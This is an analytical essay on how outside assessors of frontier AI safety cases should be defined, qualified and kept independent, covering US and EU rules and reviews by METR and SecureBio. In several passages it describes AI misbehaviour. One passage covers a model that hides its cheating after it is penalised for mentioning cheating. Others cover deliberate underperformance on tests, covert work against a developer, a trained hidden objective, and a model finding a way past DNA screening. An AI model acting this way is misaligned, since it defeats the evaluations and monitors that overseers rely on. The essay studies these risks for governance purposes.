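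The authority would also need enough expertise to supervise its designees. Government AI institutes have some of this expertise. Their specialists could repeat some of a developer's biology and cyberattack tests, though not necessarily for every model. They would have more trouble checking claim (c), that the model does not covertly work against its developer, because experts don't agree on which tests would settle it. The FAA's rule against appointing designees it cannot manage would be worth copying. For example, an institute with two people who understood covert behaviour in models should not authorise fifty company employees to make findings about it.

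The FAA can learn a lot about a DER by sampling a few of the many similar forms that person submits. But a frontier developer might release only a handful of major models a year, with a few critical findings about each, and a serious mistake in any finding could be catastrophic. An institute should therefore examine all of those findings, so delegation would save it little work.

The last requirement is that these engineers be protected from their employer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, offers some protection. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees who assess critical safety risks for reporting certain serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it does not give anyone the status of a designee, or specifically protect an employee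 who refuses to sign because the evidence is incomplete. In aviation, refusing for that reason is an ordinary part of a designee's job.

A developer could add protections for its designees by contract. People outside the product teams could set designees' pay and decide whether to lay them off, and the developer could agree to give a government institute its reasons before removing one. The institute could interview that designee privately. Designees would still have an interest in the company's success, particularly if they own shares in it.

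Even if AI had the institutions that aviation has, delegation would suit it less well. Aviation regulators delegate mainly because they have a huge number of findings to make, most of them about matters that engineers understand well. Frontier AI requires fewer critical findings, but most concern new matters, which the FAA is most inclined to decide itself. A regulator that applied the FAA's approach strictly to the hypothetical model would judge all three main claims itself.

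Company employees could still make some of the smaller findings that support those claims. For example, they could confirm that the model that employees will use is the same saved version the evaluators tested, that the monitoring software records every session, or that engineers have switched on all the safeguards described in the safety case. These questions have definite answers, insiders can check them quickly, and an outsider can repeat a sample without settling any scientific dispute. The developer could start now by naming a qualified employee for each check, recording the limits of their authority, and giving the signed results to the outside organisation that judges the three claims. That organisation should treat the results as company statements unless a public authority backs them.

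## Meeting the legal definitions of an independent AI assessor

A developer that hires an outside organisation to judge its safety case may soon have to choose one that meets legal requirements. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require or encourage outside checks on frontier model developers. Their definitions of a suitable assessor differ so much that the same organisation could qualify in Illinois but not in Europe.

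### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves.

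The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the Commission's AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission may appoint panel members, or other experts who meet the same criteria, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law requires an annual audit of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). This requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

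California enacted two laws in September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which would assess the risks of AI systems. The California State Senate describes this as a voluntary framework in a press release. The second, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO or an auditor.

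A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further by requiring an annual audit of any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed IVO. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee on 23 July. It was still there in early September, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

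The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, is a voluntary one-page agreement between President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists this as one of four layers of control, alongside the company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks it, and board oversight.

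### What the outsider has to judge

Most of these outsiders would not judge a safety case. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own safety framework. Cooley (2026) considers this a significant change because companies must now demonstrate that their processes work as intended instead of only describing them. But a developer could write a weak framework, follow it exactly and receive a clean audit. Auditors under AB 1405 check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and auditors under the Accord check whether controls work as intended. The Code's external evaluators test the model, so they supply evidence for a safety case but may not judge its argument.

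The FRONTIER Act's IVO comes closest to an assessor of a safety case. It would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The IVO would therefore have to weigh benefits to society as well as dangers, which a railway assessor never has to do. The bill also covers models that only the developer's employees use, so it would apply to the hypothetical model if the developer is large enough.

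### The definitions compared

The FRONTIER Act has two rows in this table because its auditors and IVOs have to meet different definitions.

| Instrument | Who picks | Who pays | Expertise required | Ties barred, and for how long | Who sees the report | If nobody qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office | Not specified; normally the developer | Significant expertise in the risk, plus skill and experience in testing models | Financial, operational or management dependence on the developer; no set period | AI Office receives available reports | Developer may proceed after a proper search, but must allow for the added uncertainty |
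| EU scientific panel (law) | European Commission | Public funds | Scientific or technical expertise in AI | Lack of independence from any AI provider; no set period in the Act | AI Office | Commission may look outside the panel, using the same criteria |
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Developer | Presumably the developer | Demonstrated competence, including in frontier AI safety | Current financial interest in the developer | State authorities; the public sees a summary and a redacted copy | Duty begins on a fixed date, whether or not auditors are available |
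| California SB 813 (law; criteria due by 2028) | State designates; developer may then hire | Developer may pay market rates | Sufficient technical expertise; agency will set the details | Operational or management dependence, or control by the developer; no set period | Not specified; state receives an annual report on the IVO's methods and funding | No duty to hire an IVO |
| California AB 1405 (law; registration from 2029) | Developer, from the register | Developer may pay reasonable compensation | Team must together have the skills for the audit | Interests likely to impair judgement; relevant employment in the past 12 months | Developer | No exception that lets an unregistered auditor do the work |
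| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Developer | Developer may pay, but not according to the result | Demonstrated competence, including experience of hiring frontier safety experts | Current financial interest of either party in the other | Developer, then federal authorities and the public in redacted form | Duty begins on a fixed date |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Government licenses; developer then picks | Presumably the developer | Staff qualifications and methods that the government finds adequate | Lack of independence from the AI industry; rules to follow | Government and developer at the same time; the public sees a redacted copy | Duty begins up to a year after the first IVO with capacity gets a licence |
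| White House Accord (voluntary) | Developer | Not specified | None specified | None specified | Independent committee of the developer's board | No rule |

### Who decides that an assessor is qualified

The Code has the most specific test of expertise. An evaluator must know the particular risk well and have technical skill and experience in testing models. A virologist who has never tested a model would therefore not qualify alone to evaluate claim (a), about biological weapons. Evaluators also need suitable information security and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer decides whether evaluators meet these requirements, but must explain its choice in the model report it sends to the AI Office.

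Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but they don't have to demonstrate it to a public body before the audit. The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase for its annual auditors, and also requires them to have experience employing or contracting with people who have expertise in frontier safety. A large accounting firm could argue that it met this condition by once hiring a single specialist, even one who has since left. But the audit report would have to list the people who took part, so readers could find out whether any of them were specialists.

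California's register could easily mislead clients about auditors' skills. To register, an auditor must give the state its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and its standard procedures. AB 1405 requires each audit team to have the necessary skills, but registration doesn't test them. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. However, the law also requires auditors to display their registration number on advertisements, and a client who sees the number there may never see the notice.

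A public body would check competence more closely before designating an IVO under SB 813 or licensing one under the FRONTIER Act. An applicant for a federal licence would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, the technical qualifications of its staff, and a plan for keeping its methods current. Expert panels could advise the government on particular risks. An IVO could use specialist subcontractors, but they would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, so it couldn't use, for example, a biologist who also works for the developer.

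The federal licence would be a stronger check than accreditation on the railways because the government could also judge the IVO by its results. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks. The IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and could show that the developer had failed to make it. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO might keep its licence for years.

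### Which ties make an assessor unsuitable

Rules against "financial interest" and "financial dependence" exclude different people. An audit firm that earns 80% of its income from one developer but owns none of its shares should fail the Code's test, because it depends heavily on the developer. It would probably pass a rule against financial interests, which are usually shares, loans or similar stakes. Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, summarises the Illinois rule as a ban on auditors with a financial interest in the developer. If the courts read that phrase narrowly, the rule would not cover the most common reason for an auditor to be lenient.

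The Code requires evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. SB 813 closely follows this wording but omits "financial". Instead, it tells the agency to consider whether an IVO keeps its financial relationships from affecting its judgement, and it expressly allows payment at market rates. This is more realistic for an organisation that earns its income from assessments, but it is also easier to satisfy with a written policy. The agency only has to consider these points when it writes its criteria, so the final test could be looser or stricter.

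AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on conflicts. Auditors may not judge a system or control that they materially designed, developed or operated for the client. An audit firm may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the past 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. A safety researcher who left the hypothetical developer 13 months ago could therefore audit controls they once helped to run, unless the wider ban on relationships that impair judgement applied to them.

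The legislature weakened AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. Earlier versions would have barred an auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting one only while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer could legally apply as soon as the audit ends. Some restriction matters because developers employ most of the experts in the field, but a longer ban might have discouraged those experts from becoming auditors.

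AB 1405 treats licensed accountants separately. They count as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's own rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience of rules about fees and conflicts of interest, but an accounting licence doesn't show that its holder understands AI.

Several instruments use the word "independent" but give few or no criteria for it. The Accord gives none, so each company decides who qualifies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they would help define what counts as a good audit of themselves.

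The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem with its IVOs. It requires independence from the whole "artificial intelligence industry" without defining either term. Taken literally, this could exclude every organisation whose income comes from assessing AI companies, including the IVOs themselves once they had clients. It could also exclude a university laboratory with a grant from a chipmaker. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write rules on conflicts and funding, and the number of IVOs that could exist would depend on those rules. The EU panel raises a similar question because its members must be independent of every AI provider, not just the one whose model they examine.

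### Who gets the report first

An assessor's independence is worth less if the developer can negotiate the findings before anyone else sees them. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it would do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether it thought that was enough.

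The bill's annual audit gives the developer more control. The auditor reports to the developer, which publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Carahsoft describes a similar arrangement in Illinois, where copies go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give a report only to the client. The auditor must keep it for ten years, but the law gives the public no right to read it.

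### When no suitable assessor exists

The Code lets a developer go without external evaluators if it searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office. A developer may also skip external evaluation for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model.

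This resembles the American guidance on nuclear waste, which allows reviewers who are less independent if the organisers explain why they couldn't find more independent ones. The Code's version is open to a different kind of abuse, because a developer could offer poor terms or too little time, receive no serious applications, and then claim a shortage. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the call, the terms and the list of people the developer rejected. The Code also doesn't quantify "extra uncertainty", so a developer could mention it in one sentence and release the model anyway.

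Illinois instead sets a date. From 2028, a developer without an auditor could face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalties give companies a strong reason to help create a market for audits. They also give a company that can't find a good auditor a reason to hire a poor one, because the law specifies when the audit is due more precisely than what makes an auditor good.

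The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this for IVOs by waiting until a licensed one has "capacity to accept an engagement". But once a single small IVO had room for one client, every very large developer would need an IVO a year later, however few the government had licensed by then. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report annually on IVOs' number, capacity and independence, so Congress would probably hear about a shortage, but the developers' duty would continue in the meantime.

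### A nonprofit with free computing

Suppose a nonprofit research group wants to judge the hypothetical developer's safety case. It uses resources worth $5 million a year, including $1 million of free computing from that developer. It uses $200,000 of the computing to test the developer's model and $800,000 for its own unrelated research. It owns no shares in the developer, and nobody has promised it anything for a favourable opinion.

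The $200,000 should cause little trouble under most of the definitions, because it covers computing that the tests need and leaves the nonprofit with nothing of value when they end. The Code also calls for developers to give external evaluators the resources they need for testing.

The $800,000 is a gift that the developer can stop giving. Under the Accord, the developer may still call the nonprofit independent. The nonprofit would probably qualify in Illinois too, since receiving a gift doesn't give it a financial interest in the developer. For its annual audit, the FRONTIER Act also bars auditors in which the developer has a financial interest, but a donor doesn't normally own part of the organization it supports. The bill forbids any payment that depends on the audit's results, but this rule would be hard to enforce against a developer that quietly let the gift end a year after a critical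 report.

Under the Code, the nonprofit's independence depends on what would happen without the gift. The $800,000 is 16% of its resources. If a foundation would readily replace the money, the nonprofit can fairly argue that it isn't dependent. If the loss would end its main research project and cost several people their jobs, the nonprofit should fail the test.

SB 813 names nonprofits among the organisations that can be AI auditors, and it doesn't list financial dependence as a disqualification. But a nonprofit might be operationally dependent on a developer if its research runs on the developer's machines, because the developer could halt that research by closing an account. Computing credits with an unrelated cloud company would be safer. The agency hasn't published its criteria, so it's not yet clear whether the nonprofit would qualify.

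The nonprofit would probably not qualify as independent under AB 1405. The test is whether a relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence, and most people would expect an $800,000 gift to do so. The law allows reasonable payment for an audit, but this gift pays for something else.

The nonprofit would also have trouble getting a federal IVO licence. The usual way to depend less on one donor is to find several, which might well help under the Code. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could make things worse if the other donors were also AI developers, because the nonprofit would then depend on more of the industry. The same difficulty arises with the EU panel, although it appoints individuals rather than organisations. A researcher from the nonprofit would have to declare their interests publicly, and the Commission would decide whether someone paid by a group that partly relies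 on AI companies is independent of them.

The nonprofit could avoid most of these problems by keeping the $200,000 for testing and refusing the $800,000, or by getting its research computing from a foundation or public programme. If it can't afford to refuse, it depends on the developer, even if Illinois would accept it as an auditor. The developer should then look for another assessor, but the nonprofit could still supply evidence as an evaluator, with the gift disclosed in the safety case.

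## Deciding what the AI assessor must know

Illinois and California expect auditors to be competent, but their laws barely describe the expertise required. The hypothetical developer therefore has to write its own list of what an assessor must know. Safety engineers and machine learning researchers would prioritize different knowledge.

### The case for safety engineers

Safety engineers know how to look for dangers that nobody has mentioned. In one common form of hazard analysis, which the chemical industry developed in the 1960s, a team applies a fixed list of words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a plant. For a pipe, the team has to ask what would happen with no flow, too much flow or reverse flow, even if everyone thinks reverse flow is impossible. An AI assessor could similarly go through every place where a model runs, asking who can reach it there and what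 happens if a safeguard is missing.

That routine might have caught an omission at Anthropic. The company's February 2026 risk report did not consider the platforms on which contractors chat with models to provide human feedback. Bioweapon filters were off for 133 million of these chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An assessor with a complete list of the ways to reach the model and the filters on each could have found this gap without any knowledge of neural networks.

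Engineers also know that safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose a developer has three filters, and each misses one dangerous request in 100. If the misses are independent, one dangerous request in a million gets past all three. But if a tenth of each filter's misses have a cause that makes the other two fail as well, such as a gap in shared training data, about one in 1,000 gets through. A safety case that assumed independence would understate the danger a thousandfold, even if the test of each filter was accurate.

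An organisation can also drift, gradually accepting what it would once have refused. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged booster rocket seals on several earlier shuttle flights. Managers came to regard the damage as acceptable because those shuttles had returned safely.

An assessor who knows this history will compare a developer's safety limits with its earlier ones. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be better, since "significantly help" is vague. A safety engineer would still ask who proposed the change and whether they had already seen the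 test results.

### The case for machine learning researchers

Machine learning researchers can object that these methods work best when engineers know what each part of a system does. Nobody designed the steps by which a language model reaches an answer, so an assessor mostly has to infer its abilities from its behaviour. People who have not worked with such models can misread that behaviour.

Suppose evaluators give a model 100 laboratory planning problems and it solves 20. An engineer used to valves might treat 20% as a property of the model. A researcher would ask how many attempts it had, which tools it could use and how long it could work. If the model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The 89% figure matters more for an attacker who can recognise a correct answer.

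High scores can mislead too, because the questions may have been in the model's training data. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, keeps some tasks private and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on tasks that others have seen. It also puts unique pieces of text, called canary strings, into its tests to help it search for leaks. A model that scored 90% on the shared tasks and 60% on equally hard private ones would probably have learned some of the answers.

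The strongest reason to insist on this expertise is that training can change what a safety measurement means. Suppose the developer's monitor flags 5% of a model's work because its written reasoning mentions cheating. The developer then penalises the model for such reasoning, and the rate drops to 0.1%. The model may still be cheating but have learned not to mention it. Researchers at OpenAI reported this result in 2025. An assessor who didn't know about it could accept the lower rate as good evidence for claim (c), about covert behaviour.

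Safety engineers and machine learning experts could each hire the other as advisers, so they mostly disagree about who should lead. Safety engineers can point out that their methods have already spread from chemical plants to railways and aircraft, with subject experts supplying the knowledge specific to each industry. Machine learning experts can reply that a lead assessor who cannot tell a weak test from a strong one will have to trust whichever adviser sounds most confident.

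### What one published review needed

A review by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, offers some evidence on this. In March and April 2026, METR examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that argued there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The worry is that AI systems could take over research, including AI research, and advance it dangerously fast.

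Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to show what the model could not do, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades its criticisms by severity. The last column of this table adds the knowledge a reviewer would need to make each criticism.

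| What METR found | Severity | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous research, without arguing that it would be automated first | Significant | Analysis of arguments; biology and cybersecurity to settle the point |
| AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it | Significant | Hazard analysis; how AI research works |
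| The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%" | Significant | Survey design; estimating risk |
| Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Experiments with people; drawing out a model's abilities |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Checking a summary against the records |
| Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Survey design |
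| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | Survey design |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Statistics |

Most of these criticisms concern the survey, and neither profession is especially known for survey skills. A good social scientist with little knowledge of AI could have found several of them. For example, an employee who put the chance at 49% and one who put it at 0.1% would have had to give the same answer. METR suggests adding an option below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

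Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from its correspondence with Anthropic, and dropped the criticism from its updated review because it expected the company to correct the report.

The small sample matters more than its "minor" grade may suggest. Even if the 15 respondents had been a random sample of a large staff and had all thought the threshold was unmet, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 18% of the staff thought otherwise. The survey would also measure the staff's opinions rather than the model's abilities.

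Experience with AI was essential for judging how far to trust those opinions. METR based its doubts partly on its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. In the best-known trial, from 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be poor at judging how AI affects their own productivity.

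METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but relied on evidence other than Anthropic's. It had run its own tests of the model, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. The hypothetical developer's assessor would not have a record of public use, because only employees will use the model. The assessor would need people who can design and run new tests, as well as people who can criticise a document.

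METR mainly tests models, and it found both of the large gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. This is evidence that people other than safety engineers can find flaws in a safety argument. However, Anthropic had already chosen the danger and written the argument, so METR did not have to list the hazards from scratch. The contractor platforms were outside the section it reviewed. The case for including safety engineers is therefore strongest at the start of an assessment, when somebody has to ask what the developer has left out.

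METR thought AI research was probably a good early warning for other fields, but said it had not investigated this deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

### What biologists add

SecureBio can supply some of that missing knowledge. It has piloted a review of an Anthropic risk report, and its tests of OpenAI's models illustrate the kind of question that only a subject expert can answer.

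SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test on DNA synthesis screening, the checks companies make before producing DNA to order. A "railfree" variant of the model found a way past certain screening systems. SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out.

A machine learning researcher could measure how often the model finds this method, and a safety engineer could add it to the list of hazards, but judging how inconvenient it is takes someone who has ordered DNA and worked with it in a laboratory. Even then, an assessor should ask for more detail than "inconvenient", because an extra week of work might stop an impatient beginner but not a patient one.

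Biologists are also needed to explain how knowing a procedure differs from being able to do it. SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they beat every human expert's score on its knowledge tests. Their results were strong but less conclusive on tasks that required them to work with tools. A person can know every step of growing a virus and still ruin the culture through poor technique, so a model's high score on a written test may be weak evidence of how much it would help a novice in the lab.

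Written tests are attractive partly because they are easy to mark and compare. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the biological risk tests in developers' published descriptions of their models. Automatically marked questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The shares may have changed since, but an assessor for claim (a), about biological weapons, should find out how much of the evidence comes from such questions.

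*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's team as combining virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. The review does not mention safety engineering, so the developer would probably have to find that expertise elsewhere.

### A competence matrix for the three claims

A competence matrix lists the kinds of knowledge a job requires and the evidence that somebody has each kind. This is a possible version for the hypothetical safety case, in which claim (a) is about biological weapons, claim (b) is that safeguards stop misuse, and claim (c) is about covert behaviour.

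| Competence | (a) | (b) | (c) | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology and weapons risks | Essential | Helpful | – | Recent practical work with relevant methods; can explain which model answers would save a novice time |
| Human studies, surveys and statistics | Essential | Helpful | Helpful | Has designed or reviewed controlled studies; finds faults planted in a sample study |
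| Drawing out a model's abilities | Essential | Essential | Essential | Has obtained much better results from a model than a basic test did, and can explain how |
| Getting past safeguards | Helpful | Essential | Helpful | Bypasses of recent systems that a developer has confirmed |
| Training and covert behaviour | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | Has trained models and investigated their misbehaviour; detects a fault planted in a test model |
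| Hazard analysis and shared causes of failure | Essential | Essential | Essential | Past hazard lists, including hazards that the designers had missed |
| Analysis of safety arguments | Essential | Essential | Essential | Past reviews of safety cases; finds missing steps in an unfamiliar one |
| How organisations drift | Helpful | Essential | Essential | Has investigated accidents or inspected a company's safety management |

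No single person is likely to have all of this, so the matrix applies to the team. But the matrix should name the person who provides each essential competence. Otherwise an organisation could win the work by listing a famous virologist in its bid and then assign somebody else.

Evidence from past work is strongest when the work closely matches the task. For claim (c), a good example would be METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined an argument that two models posed very little risk of sabotage. A published paper on a new way to train models would be weaker evidence, because writing one does not require finding faults in somebody else's safety argument.

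Testing candidates with planted faults is useful because the results do not depend on reputation. The developer could ask an outside body to prepare a short safety case containing a fault, such as an uplift study whose two groups began with different levels of skill. Candidates would then have a day to find it. In 2025, Anthropic ran a more ambitious exercise in which it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which failed, could use the model but could not see its internal workings or training data. A poor result may therefore reflect poor access, so every candidate should get the same access.

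Some of this evidence goes out of date quickly. An engineer who learned hazard analysis 15 years ago can probably still do it well, but someone who last tried to get past a model's safeguards two years ago may know only tricks that no longer work. The developer could reasonably ask for work from the past year for the rows on drawing out abilities, getting past safeguards and covert behaviour, and accept older experience for the others.

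The team also needs a lead who will make its specialists talk to each other. If the model underperformed on purpose in the biology tests, the biologist might conclude only that the model is weak, and the researcher working on claim (c) might never look at the biology results. Judging by METR's review, machine learning researchers should make up much of this team, and one of them could lead it. A safety engineer should join before the developer settles its list of hazards, and should have the right to add to it.

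### Who could certify these skills

Developers usually judge their assessors' competence themselves. Anthropic has added one outside check. The company says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has had the power to approve its choice of external reviewers. The trustees can reject an unsuitable reviewer, but to recognise one they would need advice from specialists and something like the matrix above.

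The British Institution of Engineering and Technology's code of practice on competence for safety-related systems practitioners (2016) could help turn the matrix into a certificate. It grades people separately for each job, such as hazard analysis or independent safety assessment, as a supervised practitioner, a practitioner or an expert. An engineer can therefore be an expert in one job and need supervision in another. These grades make the nuclear industry's phrase "suitably qualified and experienced" more specific, and they could apply to each row of the matrix.

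Certification of organisations has gone further. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its work. An auditor who meets the standard should be able to tell whether a developer follows its procedure for testing models, but not necessarily whether the tests are good. The standard would therefore help most with the last row of the matrix.

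A licence is stronger than a certificate because nobody may do the work without one. In 2013 the American national council that sets engineering licence exams introduced one for software engineers, but the law seldom required the licence for writing software and few employers asked for it, so most programmers had little reason to spend months preparing. Only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019.

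This failure shows that a voluntary exam needs clients who will insist on it. People would certainly take a licensing exam for AI assessors if a law required a licensed assessor to judge every frontier safety case. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, had raised a more serious objection in 1999, when it opposed licensing software engineers partly because it thought licensing was premature.

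In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government saw professional certification or registration as a promising aim, but planned to begin with a group of interested organisations that would work on a code of ethics and a skills framework. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also examined in 2025 whether AI assurance should become a profession. Both the roadmap and the institute's study are about AI assurance in general, which includes work such as checking a bank's lending software for bias, and someone could be excellent at that without knowing how to judge claim (a) or (c).

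### Licensing now or later

Without an entry requirement, a developer that wants an easy review could choose a weak assessor, perhaps from a register like California's that doesn't test skill, and the public would have trouble telling the difference. A licence would exclude some unqualified people, and the authorities could revoke it from those who do careless work.

But the methods an exam would test are changing very quickly. An exam written when models still did worse than experts on written biology tests might have concentrated on how to run such tests. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 had beaten every expert's score on SecureBio's test, so knowing how to run one had become much less useful for showing that a model was safe. Anthropic's autonomy tests lost their value in a similar way. If the law had required assessors to use either kind of test, they might have kept producing reassuring or meaningless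 numbers for years, because examiners and legislators usually revise their rules slowly.

Licensing assessors too early could also settle the dispute between the two professions by accident. An exam written by safety engineers might exclude the people who know how to draw out a model's abilities, while one written by machine learning researchers might make hazard analysis optional. Early licensing would also reduce an already small supply of assessors.

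For now, narrow certificates would be better than a licence. Each would cover one row of the matrix, depend mainly on an exercise with planted faults, and expire after about a year in fast-changing subjects. An assessor without a certificate could still do the work, but would have to publish other evidence of its competence.

Regulators could find out when a licence for assessors would make sense by giving the same safety case to several well-regarded teams that do not consult each other. If the teams found largely the same serious faults, examiners would have an agreed standard for marking candidates. If each team found different faults, an exam would mostly test whether candidates agreed with the people who wrote it.

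## Finding qualified people outside the developers

The hypothetical developer now has to find an organisation with the abilities its assessors need, and it won't have many to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Developers have some interest in describing a shortage, since it gives them an excuse not to hire outside assessors, but the leading evaluators are small.

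In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest sorting candidates in two steps, first by whether they are capable and then by whether they are suitable. The method was meant for people who write tests, but it also works for assessors. In frontier AI, few candidates pass the first step, and almost all of them have some tie to a developer, such as shares, a past job, a contract, free computing or the hope of being given access again next year.

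### Nonprofit evaluators

METR is the best known of the nonprofits. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, and TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* put its staff at 20 in early 2024. By October 2026 it still had fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC (2026). METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments made over the previous six months.

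METR does not take payment from developers for its assessments, but it does accept free model access and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. It says Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that have supplied these. With $71 million, METR could buy some of the tokens itself if a developer stopped providing them, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer refused to sell. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account of evaluating the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

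METR has experience testing what models can do on their own and criticising developers' arguments about risk, which suits it to judging claim (c), that the model does not covertly work against its developer. But it is busy. Between March and September 2026 it published at least seven pieces of work done in partnership with developers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR staff were working inside Anthropic. OpenAI plans two further METR assessments.

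The repeat work also reduces METR's technical independence. In March 2026 it attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents to find their weaknesses. If Anthropic improved those systems on METR's advice, METR would later be judging a safeguard it had helped to design. Under the American nuclear waste guidance, the safeguard would then need a different reviewer, who might be hard to find.

SecureBio could judge claim (a), about biological weapons. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It currently has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, and Anthropic says it will consider raising that level after the review. This could give SecureBio a reason to soften its findings, though nothing suggests that it will.

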